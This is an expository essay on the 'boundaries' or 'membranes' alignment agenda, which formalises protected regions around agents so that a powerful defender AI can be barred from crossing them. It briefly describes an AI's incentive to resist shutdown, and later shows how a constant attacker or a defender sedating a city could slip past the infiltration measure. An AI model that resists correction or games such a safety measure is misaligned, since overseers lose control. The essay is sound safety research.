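# Formal agent boundaries as a limit on where a powerful AI may intervene

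## A proposal to keep a powerful AI out of other agents' protected regions

The "boundaries" or "membranes" agenda is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to act as people intend. Researchers propose to mathematically define a protected region around each person or other agent, and to forbid a powerful AI from acting across its edge. Three people did most of the work. Andrew Critch is a mathematician who works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. David Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", directs a programme on AI safety at ARIA, a British government research funder. Chris Lakin gathered the scattered writing and helped to organise two workshops.

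An AI strong enough to find and stop a dangerous AI is also strong enough to hurt anyone else, so whoever deploys it needs some assurance about what it will leave alone. The proposal aims to provide this. Two other approaches are to give the AI human values as its goal, or to make it *corrigible*, meaning that it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a problem with each, following a list that davidad drew up in 2023. Human values are complex and depend on context, and a small mistake in writing them down could be catastrophic. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because shutdown would prevent an agent from pursuing almost any goal, which gives it a reason to resist.

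The boundaries proposal requires a powerful AI to stay out of certain regions. Nobody has to tell the AI what a good life is, and it does not have to defer to anyone's wishes on every point. Here, the *defender* is the powerful AI under this constraint, a *protected party* is a person or other agent whose boundary the defender must not cross, and a *hostile system* is an AI or other agent that crosses such boundaries or is about to.

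### What Critch meant by a boundary

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) begins with examples of boundaries in living systems: a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a local computer network's firewall, a state's border, and the lasting separation of two social groups. Each is a physical or cognitive layer between a system and its surroundings that the system must maintain to keep existing. Critch says he does not mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", though some norms do protect boundaries. In his example, a man wants to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking is the procedure for crossing it.

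Some of these examples fit the idea of a natural boundary better than others. A membrane exists whether or not anyone believes in it, while a national border exists largely through a treaty and the guards who enforce it. A reader who commented on davidad and Lakin (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, made a related point that property and municipalities could have several possible boundaries, and that local law and custom determine which ones apply. The idea of a natural edge is fairly secure for bodies, but somebody has to decide where the edges of territory and possessions run, and a defender would be enforcing that decision.

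Critch wants to use boundaries where alignment researchers usually use preferences. In a passage reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023), he says he treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences and expects them to be a better basis for a working relationship between humanity and AI. His reason is that an observer has to infer preferences from behaviour, which in humans is inconsistent, but can detect a boundary from outside. For example, one can measure how much events in a street affect what happens inside a house without asking what the residents want. Some preferences might also be directly observable, such as a program's goals written in its source code. But hidden preferences are usually hidden behind a boundary, and the boundary is then easier to find.

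Respecting boundaries is also different from producing good results. In a comment under Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov imagined an AI that ignores every human boundary and steers the world to the outcome that is best for humanity by the correct standard. He thought this almost certainly impossible in practice. Such an outcome might still satisfy the goal of an AI designed to pursue human values, even though reaching it would violate a boundary constraint.

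Critch's first argument for the concept comes from the theory of bargaining. John Nash's solution to a two-party negotiation picks the agreement that maximises the product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the agreement to the two parties and d₁ and d₂ are what each falls back on if the talks fail. Suppose two people are dividing £100, care only about money, and get nothing without a deal. If the first takes x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. Now let the first party credibly threaten to break £40 worth of the second's windows if there is no deal. The second party's fallback drops to −40, the product becomes x(140 − x), and the solution moves to x = 70. The threat has earned £20.

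The formula doesn't rule this out, because it needs fixed fallback points but provides no way to fix them. Critch notes that Nash discussed this limitation in 1953. People have homes to go back to, and laws and customs that stop others from attacking them there. Critch therefore proposes to base the fallback points on the boundaries that exist before bargaining begins. He looks first for a physical barrier, then for a social convention that protects one, and failing both, for a convention that the parties would have accepted from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position. A system much stronger than the people it deals with could otherwise push their fallback as low as it liked. Critch writes that whether AI causes human extinction is very much a matter of whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

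Critch had claimed that most formal descriptions of rational agents leave boundaries out. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that Karl Friston and his colleagues in theoretical neuroscience had written dozens of papers on the boundaries of living systems, and that biologists who study how organisms maintain themselves had their own literature. Critch agreed and restricted his claim to economics, game theory and other fields built on utility functions.

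### From a concept to a safety rule

In December 2022, davidad turned Critch's concept into a rule for AI by adding boundaries to his Open Agency Architecture, a plan for checking an AI's proposals against a formal model of the world before anyone acts on them. The plan depends on the conjecture that there is a set of features of the world's future course that humans can understand, and that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and would make humanity's survival very likely. Boundary violations were his leading candidate for those features.

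A month later, davidad restated the aim more briefly in a comment included in Lakin's compilation. His favourite target for a powerful AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He offered this as a more specific version of ending the "acute risk period", when one careless or malicious project could cause a catastrophe. He described it as far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than human values, and far less "anti-natural or buck-passing" than corrigibility.

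The first comparison is about how much ethics the designers must get right. Davidad wanted to include very little. According to an explanation of his plan from April 2023, also in the compilation, the rule would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but would do nothing about cancer, which happens inside the body's own boundary. In the comparison with corrigibility, "anti-natural" refers to the incentive to resist shutdown. "Buck-passing" presumably means that a corrigible AI is only as safe as the people who control it, who must still decide what it should do to everyone else.

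The middle position may be less modest than it looks. In their 2024 dialogue, davidad and Lakin agreed that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that designers would probably have to specify clean air, clean water and a manageable number of other things separately. Drawing up that list is a small version of the task of writing down human values.

### Leaving boundaries alone and defending them

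Telling an AI not to cross boundaries is different from telling it to defend them. Suppose a caretaker in a block of flats holds a master key. If his employer tells him never to enter a flat uninvited, he can fully obey by sitting in his office while a burglar robs the flats on the third floor. If she tells him to make sure nobody enters a flat uninvited, he has to intervene, and he may conclude that the surest method is to search every flat every night.

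Let V(j → i) be the extent to which party j crosses the boundary of party i, and let D be the defender. The first instruction is to keep V(D → i) = 0 for every i. It concerns only the defender's own conduct, and a defender that does nothing usually satisfies it. The second is to minimize the sum of V(j → i) over all j and i. Under this instruction, the defender should cross a boundary if doing so prevents two equal crossings by others.

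Both instructions appear in davidad's writing. His January 2023 comment uses the word "defend". His August 2023 list, also in the compilation, requires an AI's plans to meet safety criteria that include not violating the natural boundaries of humans. In the February 2024 dialogue, he accepted Lakin's summary that the important thing is to locate the boundaries and "somehow protect them". He then described his ultimate goal as formalising injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, with an injunction against shutting humans out of cooperation as the most ambitious addition. An injunction against doing harm restrains the agent that receives it but does not tell that agent to prevent harm by others.

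Defence and restraint can fit together if defence is the task and restraint limits how the defender carries it out. The April 2023 explanation of his plan has roughly this structure. Most of what humans specify is prohibitions, and a smaller part describes the process that the AI is meant to accomplish. This works while the defender can do its job by, for example, repairing vulnerable software or warning people. It becomes harder when the hostile system is itself an agent with an inside and an outside, so that the formal definition gives it a boundary too, or when it runs on computers that belong to innocent people. A strict ban on crossing boundaries then protects the attacker too. An exception for attackers would let the defender in, but someone would have to define how far it may go.

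A commenter on Lakin's compilation raised this difficulty early on, objecting that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it crossed a boundary. The commenter also imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until humans have forgotten how, then stops and lets them die without touching anyone. Lakin replied to the second case that if the AI had promised support, withdrawing it was a kind of theft. He was more hesitant about the first, saying that the theory might need a rule to minimise net violations but that this came too close to utilitarianism for his taste, and he took the idea no further.

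A defender can err in the other direction. davidad's example is a patient who has agreed to surgery and an overzealous protector of boundaries that blocks the scalpel. The defender takes the instruction to defend literally, and so intrudes on the person it protects. Later writers have proposed more limited mandates for the use of force, including Eric Neyman's night-watchman AI of 2025.

### The work from 2022 to 2026

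In July 2022, Critch announced *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series with one post planned on each of four subjects: game theory, debate within the effective altruism movement, approaches to AI alignment, and existential risk. Four posts had appeared by mid-December, but two of them covered alignment, including the one with the mathematical definition, and the post on existential risk did not follow.

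Lakin took up the idea in the spring of 2023. Under the screen name Chipmonk, he set up a topic page on the forum LessWrong, where most of this work appeared, and in May he published his compilation. He preferred the word "membranes" because readers kept taking "boundaries" to mean social rules. Over the next year, he wrote a series of short posts in which he tried to turn Critch's definition into an account of what safety means for an individual agent.

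The most active period was early 2024. *Boundaries Update #1* (Lakin, 2024) reports that thirteen people met from 10 to 12 February for a Conceptual Boundaries Workshop. Critch, davidad and Lakin attended, as did Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who are known for their work on the mathematics of agency. The blogger Scott Alexander granted $40,000 for further projects and workshops. A five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in April, attended by many category theorists (mathematicians who study how structures compose). At least one participant from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, published a write-up, *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024). In the same weeks as the April workshop, davidad's ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, opened for applications with more than $74 million to spend over four years.

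The participants still had much to work out. Critch had a larger idea, *boundary protocols*, which are procedures by which agents open and close their boundaries to one another. Just before the first workshop, davidad told Lakin that this idea would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He also called the existing definition's single global clock "clearly inadequate".

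Public work on the idea has nearly stopped since late 2024. The topic page, Chipmonk (2023), *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, lists no post by any of the three main authors after one by Lakin in October 2024. A copy of the page from April 2026 has only one entry from 2025, by Gunnar Zarncke, on discovering agents without supervision. The page may be incomplete, since someone has to add each post to it, but Critch's author page on the same forum also suggests a slowdown. It has nothing between December 2024 and February 2026, and no post with "boundaries" in its title after the original series. Encultured AI, the company he now runs, had moved into health technology by autumn 2024. Lakin was still interested enough in July 2025 to comment on Neyman's proposal.

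When Critch returned to the forum, he used boundaries in moral philosophy. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) asks which moral verdicts a vast and varied population of civilisations would settle on if all of them were trying to give the same answer. Critch defines stealing as violating an agent's "resource boundaries" without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what, and argues that the civilisations would agree that stealing is bad. He lists respect for stable, mutually legible boundaries among the things they would call good. The essay adds nothing to the formal definition of boundaries and does not resolve the hard case. Critch says that he does not expect easy agreement on when self-defence excuses killing, and that he does not know how much of its resources a civilisation should spend on defending itself.

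Davidad's position has changed more. In a 2026 dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says that AI development on its present course will probably produce systems able to end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, because models trained on human writing have already learned a good deal about what goodness is. He still puts the risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. He says his ARIA programme is now moving towards tools that let large numbers of AI agents build formally verified software and hardware. Neither of them mentions the boundaries proposal. Davidad now considers individuals without overlap a useful approximation, and says the overlap between systems is "where all the value and meaning comes from". This view fits oddly with a safety rule that begins by separating one agent from the next.

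The same dialogue also shows why the question remains relevant even without the agenda. Because capable models are spreading beyond anyone's control, davidad expects a mix of superintelligent agents, some good and some coherently pursuing dangerous goals. He wants the good ones to become more effective at reducing the danger. As defenders, they would need to know where they may not intervene.

### Six ideas behind the definition

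Critch's definition draws on some standard ideas from probability theory and the study of causation. Each has a simple everyday form.

A **causal graph** is a diagram in which points stand for things that can vary and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. For example, rain makes a road wet, and a wet road increases a car's stopping distance, so the graph is rain → wet road → stopping distance.

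An **intervention** sets one variable from outside and lets everything else run as before. Hosing a road makes cars take longer to stop, but it doesn't make it rain. In a causal diagram, the intervention removes the arrow from rain to the wet road, so the wet road is no longer evidence of rain. The difference between observing and intervening matters for judging an AI's conduct, because two things can vary together without either affecting the other.

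Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, if rain affects braking only by wetting the road, a driver who can see that the road is wet learns nothing more about her stopping distance from hearing that it rained. In symbols, P(distance | wet, rain) = P(distance | wet).

A **Markov chain** is a process whose next state depends on its present state but not on how it got there. In snakes and ladders, for example, a counter's current square and the roll of the die determine where it goes next.

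**Mutual information** measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a neighbour tosses a fair coin indoors and switches on her porch light only for heads, the light carries one bit of information about the coin. If she makes a mistake at random 11 times in 100, it carries about half a bit, and if she ignores the coin, it carries none. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and larger values mean stronger dependence.

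A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For example, imagine a night clerk in a sealed booth who can communicate with the town only by telephone. If she and the town had nothing in common beforehand, a full recording of the calls is a Markov blanket, because someone who has the recording would learn nothing more about the contents of her notebook by touring the town. If people also whisper through a hole in the wall, the notebook and the town share information that the calls don't account for, which an observer could in principle measure in bits. No real skin or wall is perfectly sealed, so Critch speaks of an approximate separation, in which this shared information is small but seldom zero.

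## How a boundary is defined mathematically

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

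### The world in four parts

Let W be the set of possible states of the whole world, each specified in full detail, and let time advance in steps. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state given the present one, so the world is a Markov chain. Together with a starting distribution, T determines the probability of every possible history.

Critch divides each state of the world into four parts. For the night clerk in her sealed booth, they might be:

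- V, the viscera: the clerk's mind and her notebook.
- A, the active boundary: what she says into the telephone.
- P, the passive boundary: what she hears from it.
- E, the environment: the town.

The division has to cover everything and count nothing twice. A part such as P can be a region of space or a feature spread over many places, as long as the state of the world determines its value.

Scott Garrabrant, commenting under the post, called the clean split of the boundary into active (A) and passive (P) parts especially unrealistic, because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. In a handshake, for example, a person's hand is moved partly by its owner and partly by the other person. Critch replied that one could measure each side's control with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors, and assign each feature to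 the side with more control. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a split but doubted that the categories would be natural. The assignment affects a safety rule, because squeezing the hand interferes with its owner's actions if the hand belongs to the active boundary, but is merely something the owner perceives if it belongs to the passive boundary.

### The arrows that must be absent

The next step restricts which parts may directly affect which others from one moment to the next:

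(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) may depend on (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) may depend on (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Four parts allow sixteen arrows from one time step to the next, and the definition rules out four: E → V, E → A, V → E and V → P. The town cannot directly write in the clerk's notebook or move her lips. Her thoughts cannot reach the town or change what comes out of the earpiece unless she speaks. Influence can still travel from the town to her ear, to her mind, to her voice and back to the town, at one time step per arrow.

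Garrabrant thought the direction of the arrows was the main advance over his own thinking. The statement that a boundary separates the inside from the outside remains true if the two are swapped, but Critch's version distinguishes being influenced from influencing.

Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) presents a simpler diagram with a single boundary B between the person and the environment. It omits only two arrows, the one from inside to outside and the one from outside to inside. This diagram is easier to grasp, but it cannot distinguish a shout that reaches someone's ear from a hand that moves her arm, since both act on B.

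### Infiltration and exfiltration

Since the separation is only approximate, Critch measures the leakage in each direction with conditional mutual information:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world. Agg combines the values for each time step into one number, such as their average, a weighted average that gives later steps less weight, or their maximum.

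Suppose an observer knows everything about the clerk and her telephone at this moment and wants to predict what she will think and say next. Infiltration is the number of bits of information that the state of the town would add to that prediction. If the town reaches her only through the telephone, infiltration is zero. For exfiltration, the observer knows everything about the town and the telephone and wants to predict what happens there next. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the contents of her mind and notebook would add, and it would be positive if someone in the town could read her mind.

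If the description of the world is complete, positive infiltration always indicates a real influence from outside, because E can improve the prediction only if T depends on it. A practical model is never complete. Suppose the clerk has a dentist's appointment at three, and the model leaves out her memory of arranging it. The dentist's diary then helps to predict that she will get up at a quarter to three, so the measured infiltration is positive although nothing has passed through the wall. Critch states that his variables are not compressed descriptions and leaves those for later work, but an AI would have to use them.

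Lakin defines a boundary violation as "infiltration across human Markov blankets". Critch uses the term more narrowly, excluding crossings that a system's own decision-making allows, such as an exchange of DNA between two paramecia.

### A one-bit example

Let the inside be a single bit V, and leave out A. At every step, P and E are independent tosses of a fair coin. The next value of V is a copy of P with probability 0.9 and a copy of E with probability 0.1, so in about one step in ten the environment affects the inside directly instead of through the boundary.

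Suppose P is 1. An observer who doesn't know E expects the next V to be 1 with probability 0.95, because V can only differ from P if it copies E and E is 0. This leaves about 0.286 bits of uncertainty. If the observer learns E, then half the time E equals P and V is certain to equal P. Otherwise, V equals P with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The average is about 0.234 bits, so learning E removes 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits. By symmetry, the result is the same when P is 0, so infiltration is about 0.052 bits per step.

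If V always copies E, the observer's uncertainty falls from one bit to zero, so infiltration is 1 bit, the maximum. A leak in one step out of ten gives only about a twentieth of that.

The formula also groups everyone outside the booth into E, so it measures total infiltration but not how much comes from each party. Applying a rule that binds only the defender requires knowing the defender's share. One could split E into several parties and measure each one's contribution, but contributions don't always separate. Suppose two parties supply independent fair bits, E₁ and E₂, and V becomes 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone helps predict V, so each party's separate contribution is zero. Given the other's bit, however, each one determines V completely, so each party's contribution is a full bit. The contributions add up to zero by the first method and two bits by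 the second, although the parties together account for one bit. *Information Flows?* (2015), a critique of closely related measures, attributes such errors to using conditional mutual information to assign a joint influence to a single source. These errors could easily occur when a defender and a hostile system act on the same person.

### Decision rules and description error

The last part of the definition is a decision rule r, which Critch defines as any function that takes the present (V, A, P) and returns a probability distribution over the next (V, A). A system following such a rule might update its beliefs on what it perceives and choose an action that approximately maximises some goal, or it might take the first option that is good enough, which Critch considers more realistic.

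He then defines a *description error*, which measures how badly r predicts what the system actually does. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects r's probabilities when the system follows the true ones. Another uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. A low error doesn't mean that the system decides well, since a rule can accurately predict a gambler who bets on red every night even though the bet is a poor one.

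If some rule fits perfectly, infiltration must be zero. The rule never receives E, so if its predictions match the true probabilities in every case, those probabilities cannot change with E once V, A and P are known, which is what zero infiltration means.

In the Kullback–Leibler version, the average error of any rule at a given step is the infiltration at that step plus a second term for how poorly the rule uses V, A and P. The best possible rule reduces the second term to zero but can't reduce the first. In the one-bit example, the best rule assigns probability 0.95 to V matching P. Its error is 0.074 bits when E equals P and 0.030 bits when it doesn't, and the average, 0.052 bits, equals the infiltration. Infiltration is the part of a system's behaviour that its own state and perceptions don't account for.

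Critch also defines a *situation rule*, which predicts the next (P, E) from the present (A, P, E). It works well only when exfiltration is low. Critch says a living system has a niche if its surroundings are hospitable enough for the situation rule to remain valid.

### The clause on self-perpetuation

A rule is a *good fit* for a period if its description error, aggregated over that period, is small. Infiltration during the period then cannot have been large, and the system's own choices cannot have done much to make the rule stop applying. For example, the same rule keeps describing a person who eats, sleeps and looks before crossing the road, but it soon stops applying if she steps in front of a lorry. The requirement on the system's choices is circular, as Critch says, because the decisions must preserve the conditions under which they count as that system's decisions.

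The decision-rule clause excludes little, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule. A sealed thermos flask qualifies under the rule that its contents stay much as they are. Critch leaves open which family of rules to allow, so excluding the flask would require restricting that family. A hostile AI on well-guarded computers would also qualify, and might fit the definition better than a human being, whose skin lets in viruses. Many systems therefore have boundaries under this definition, and deciding which of them deserve protection requires a separate criterion.

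### An attacker that never varies

If V always copies E, as in the earlier case, but E is permanently held at 0, the next V is 0 whatever comes through P. The outside still controls the inside completely, but infiltration falls from 1 bit to zero because an observer who already knows that E is 0 learns nothing from being told so.

Mutual information measures how much one thing's variation accounts for another's, not how much force one exerts on the other. A hostile program that writes the same instruction into a victim's memory at every step, in every possible history, therefore scores zero on this measure. An observer could even fit a perfect decision rule to the victim, in which V becomes 0 whatever the victim perceives. Judged only by what happens, the victim looks like an autonomous system that ignores its inputs.

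Critch writes that decisions are free of direct environmental influence precisely when infiltration is zero. This is correct if every outside state has some chance of occurring alongside every state of the inside and the boundary, but it fails for the constant attacker. Critch's condition for a perfect decision rule is stricter, since it requires the rule to match T for every value of E. If that includes values that never occur, a rule that ignores E would fail this condition in the constant attacker's case, because T still makes V copy E.

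An attacker whose behavior varies can also escape detection if the variation is predictable. Infiltration at any step cannot exceed the uncertainty about E that remains once V, A and P are known. Suppose E alternates between 0 and 1, and V copies it one step later. The current V then equals the previous E, which determines the current E, so infiltration is again zero.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same effect in a larger system. They studied cellular automata, rows of cells that all update together based on their own states and their neighbours'. In one automaton, much of the row settles into a repeating background with patterns called gliders travelling across it. A measure of the same form as infiltration was close to zero in the background, because each cell's past already predicted its future. A second measure, based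 on what would happen if someone reset a neighbouring cell, was about as high there as in the gliders. Averaged over the whole run in one direction, the first measure was 0.193 bits and the second was 0.523 bits.

How much this matters for safety depends on what φ represents. If it describes a planner's uncertainty, and the planner doesn't know whether an attack will happen or what form it will take, E varies across the possible histories and the attack can add to the measured infiltration, though it may do so only briefly. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides which bit the attacker will write at every step. The first write carries 1 bit, and later ones carry none because V already contains the attacker's bit. Critch allows Agg to be either a maximum or an average. The maximum gives an infiltration of 1 bit, while an average over 1,000 steps gives 0.001 bits.

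The defender could benefit from the same gap, because its conduct may be among the most predictable things in the model once it has settled on a plan. For example, sedating everyone in a city at a constant dose, whatever they do, would add little or no infiltration after the sedation had begun. A limit on infiltration alone would therefore not reliably keep the defender out.

One possible repair is to measure what the outside could do instead of what it does. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) distinguish factual influence, measured by mutual information, from potential influence, measured by *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce. When V always copies E, the capacity is 1 bit even if E never changes. But capacity would be a poor test for a crossing, because it is high for anyone whose window a burglar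 could break, whether or not there is a burglar. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information for most purposes, partly because capacity depends on inputs that may be too rare to study. A defender needs to know what difference an actual action makes, and the counterfactual test that davidad later proposed comes closer to measuring that.

### What active inference adds and leaves out

Karl Friston's theory of active inference describes living things as systems that perceive and act in ways that keep their sensations unsurprising. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. In its equations, internal states do not directly influence external or sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active or internal states. These four missing influences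 are the same as Critch's, under different names. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already described them in words.

Critch says he built his version from scratch, using Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, because he found Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. After his second draft, he came across a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a diagram nearly identical to his own, which he found encouraging.

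Active inference also interprets what the internal states do. Friston and colleagues argue that if the separation holds, the internal states can be treated as encoding a best guess about the external ones, and the system as minimising *free energy*, an upper bound on its surprise. Critch rejects this step for three reasons. Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything. Organisms can also bargain collectively to save energy and spend it on goals of their own, which a theory of energy minimisation doesn't account for. And he thinks organisms exist because they tend to go on functioning as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. These objections apply to the interpretation, not to the diagram that both approaches share. Critch needs the system's own decisions to draw a moral distinction between what it lets in and what is forced on it, and he doesn't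 think active inference is quite right for that.

The two approaches can also mean different things by a Markov blanket. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, define it at a single moment: once the present state of the blanket is known, the present inside and the present outside are independent. They assume a steady state, in which the overall probabilities don't change with time. They also point out that this kind of blanket doesn't rule out direct influence between inside and outside, and give an example with one external variable η, one blanket variable b and one internal variable μ. Apart from random noise, the internal variable changes at the rate

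2η + 0.5b − μ.

The outside directly influences the inside, four times as strongly as the blanket does, yet the outside and inside are independent at each moment once b is known. Critch's infiltration compares the present outside with the *next* inside, so it would detect this influence. A search for blankets in snapshots of the world could therefore identify a boundary that the outside crosses all the time.

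The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues also gives a definition closer to Critch's. The whole path of the inside is independent of the whole path of the outside, given the path of the blanket and the starting states. The recording of the clerk's telephone calls is a blanket in this sense. This definition needs no steady state, so it suits creatures that grow up and die. But it requires exact independence, whereas Critch's definition measures how far a leaky boundary departs from it.

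### What Cartesian frames add and leave out

Critch describes his formalism as "a lot like a time-extended version of a Cartesian Frame", which Garrabrant introduced in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination of option and environment. Its example is a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, with a number for how much she likes each outcome.

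| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The frame consists only of the table. It has no probabilities, time steps or separate boundary, and by assumption the driver can choose either row. Infiltration therefore can't be defined within it. To represent an intruder taking control of the steering wheel, one would have to draw a different table in which the driver had fewer options.

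Frames are better suited than Critch's definition to comparing agents of different sizes. Garrabrant and colleagues define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company, and how to move between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same choice. Critch's definition can describe a person and a company separately but has no rule for relating their boundaries.

Frames also assume less about the world. Garrabrant argues in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) that the world does not come already divided into objects. One can sort a bacterium's atoms into inside and outside, but there may be no such list of parts for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, and he expects these informational organisms to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He therefore prefers to divide the set of possible *states* of the world into independent features. Critch agreed with the distinction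 and replied that his boundaries were meant to cover both cases, since social boundaries are seldom easiest to express in terms of particles. Garrabrant accepted this. A defender probably needs the abstract version, because a hostile AI may be a program running in copies on many machines. Even for a single moving body, it is disputed whether a fixed set of variables can define the boundary.

### The problem of a single clock

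Critch's definition depends on a next time step, t + 1, that is the same for the whole world. He acknowledges that this leaves out quantum mechanics and relativity, in which distant observers can disagree about the order of events, but he doesn't think the omissions make the concept useless. He also defers the question of how long a step should be, which he doesn't consider crucial.

The length of the time step can change the result completely. Suppose a system has a perfect boundary, in which E is a new coin toss at every step, P copies E, and V copies P. Infiltration is zero. If only every second step is recorded, each recorded coin toss passes through P and reaches V by the next record. The outside state then perfectly predicts the next recorded inside state, so infiltration is 1 bit. The measure counts ordinary perception as a boundary crossing because the time step is too long.

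Very short time steps cause the opposite error. A knife takes time to pass through the skin, and while it is there, a full description of the skin includes the knife. If the whole skin counts as passive boundary and the steps are short enough, nothing else in the room helps to predict what happens to the organs next, so the stabbing does not register as infiltration.

Davidad had called the global clock inadequate, and in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he said he would rather use a *partial order* of causal precedence, in which one event comes before another only if it could have affected it. Two events that could not affect each other have no order. This suits a world of separate computers and people who share no clock, and he thought it might be enough for his purposes. Garrabrant wants to go further by removing time from the foundations of the definition. His *Introduction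 to Cartesian Frames* (2020) derives a version of time from the structure of choices instead of assuming it. Davidad considered Garrabrant's approach to causation and time better still, but said it would be even harder to define boundaries within it.

The April 2024 workshop didn't settle how to define a boundary. According to the Topos Institute write-up, a small group went slowly through a talk by participant Nathaniel Virgo and found that each of them had been translating his symbols into a different kind of mathematics. They had come to argue about what "boundary" meant but didn't yet agree on what "system" or "dynamics" meant. The group drafted common definitions of a system, an interface and an interaction, but time was among the ideas it still had to define.

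## How a crossing is detected, and which harms the test misses

A rule that restrains the defender has to connect a crossing to the act that caused it, and infiltration alone does not make that connection. Davidad proposed a way to make it in a January 2024 comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (Lakin, 2024). Lakin had suggested that much of what "safety" means for a person might be that nobody pierces her membrane. A reader asked what counts as piercing and listed seven cases, from distracting someone by talking to enclosing her house in concrete. Davidad replied with a definition and a verdict on each case.

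### The counterfactual test

Davidad treats a boundary as a division of the variables in a causal model that simplifies a much more detailed physical one. For the night clerk, the simplified model is the four-part one, with no arrow directly from the town to her mind. An act pierces her boundary if this model's predictions are worse than they would have been without the act. Davidad measures the error against the best model that has the same variables but allows arrows across the boundary.

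Call the sealed model S and the leaky one L. For an act a, let

gap(a) = (error of S if a happens) − (error of L if a happens).

The act is a crossing if gap(a) is greater than gap(b), where b is the baseline course of events with which we compare the act.

Subtracting L's error removes unpredictability that has nothing to do with outsiders. If the clerk tosses a coin to decide when to eat lunch, both models predict her lunchtime equally badly and the gap stays at zero. If someone pumps gas through a hole in the wall and she falls asleep, L can use the gas to predict this and S cannot, so the gap grows.

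Davidad does not specify whether S stays fixed as a description of ordinary people or is refitted to whatever happens after the act. If one refits S and measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap for the clerk's inside equals the infiltration, so the test again misses the attacker that never varies. A fixed S detects this attacker. Suppose S predicts that a bit V inside a person will copy her perception P with probability 0.99, where P is a fair coin toss, and an attacker holds V at 0. S then gives the actual value of V a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, so its average error is about 3.3 bits per step, while L predicts V perfectly. A fixed S also fits davidad's verdicts better, since he keeps referring to what is typical of people.

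However, a fixed S also fails when someone merely does something unusual. If a book persuades an accountant to become a monk, a model of typical accountants mispredicts the rest of his life. The book's author has then pierced his boundary, unless S already allows for religious conversions. Many verdicts depend on how much of ordinary life S includes.

They also depend on the detailed model, because the defender has to use it to calculate both gaps before acting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's own internal model. A defender that calculated crossings this way, and wrongly believed a building was empty, would conclude that demolishing it crossed no boundary. Davidad's plan uses an explicit model that people can inspect, which makes such errors easier to find but does not rule them out.

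### The seven verdicts

Distracting someone by speaking to her is probably not a crossing, because speech uses the ordinary flow of information through the senses, which the simplified model already includes. Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, so the same criterion applies to both. A sound would cross the boundary if it did damage, meaning changes inside her that are not well described as changes of mind, or if it fell outside the conditions in which the model works. He mentions certain superstimuli, signals far stronger than anything the senses normally receive.

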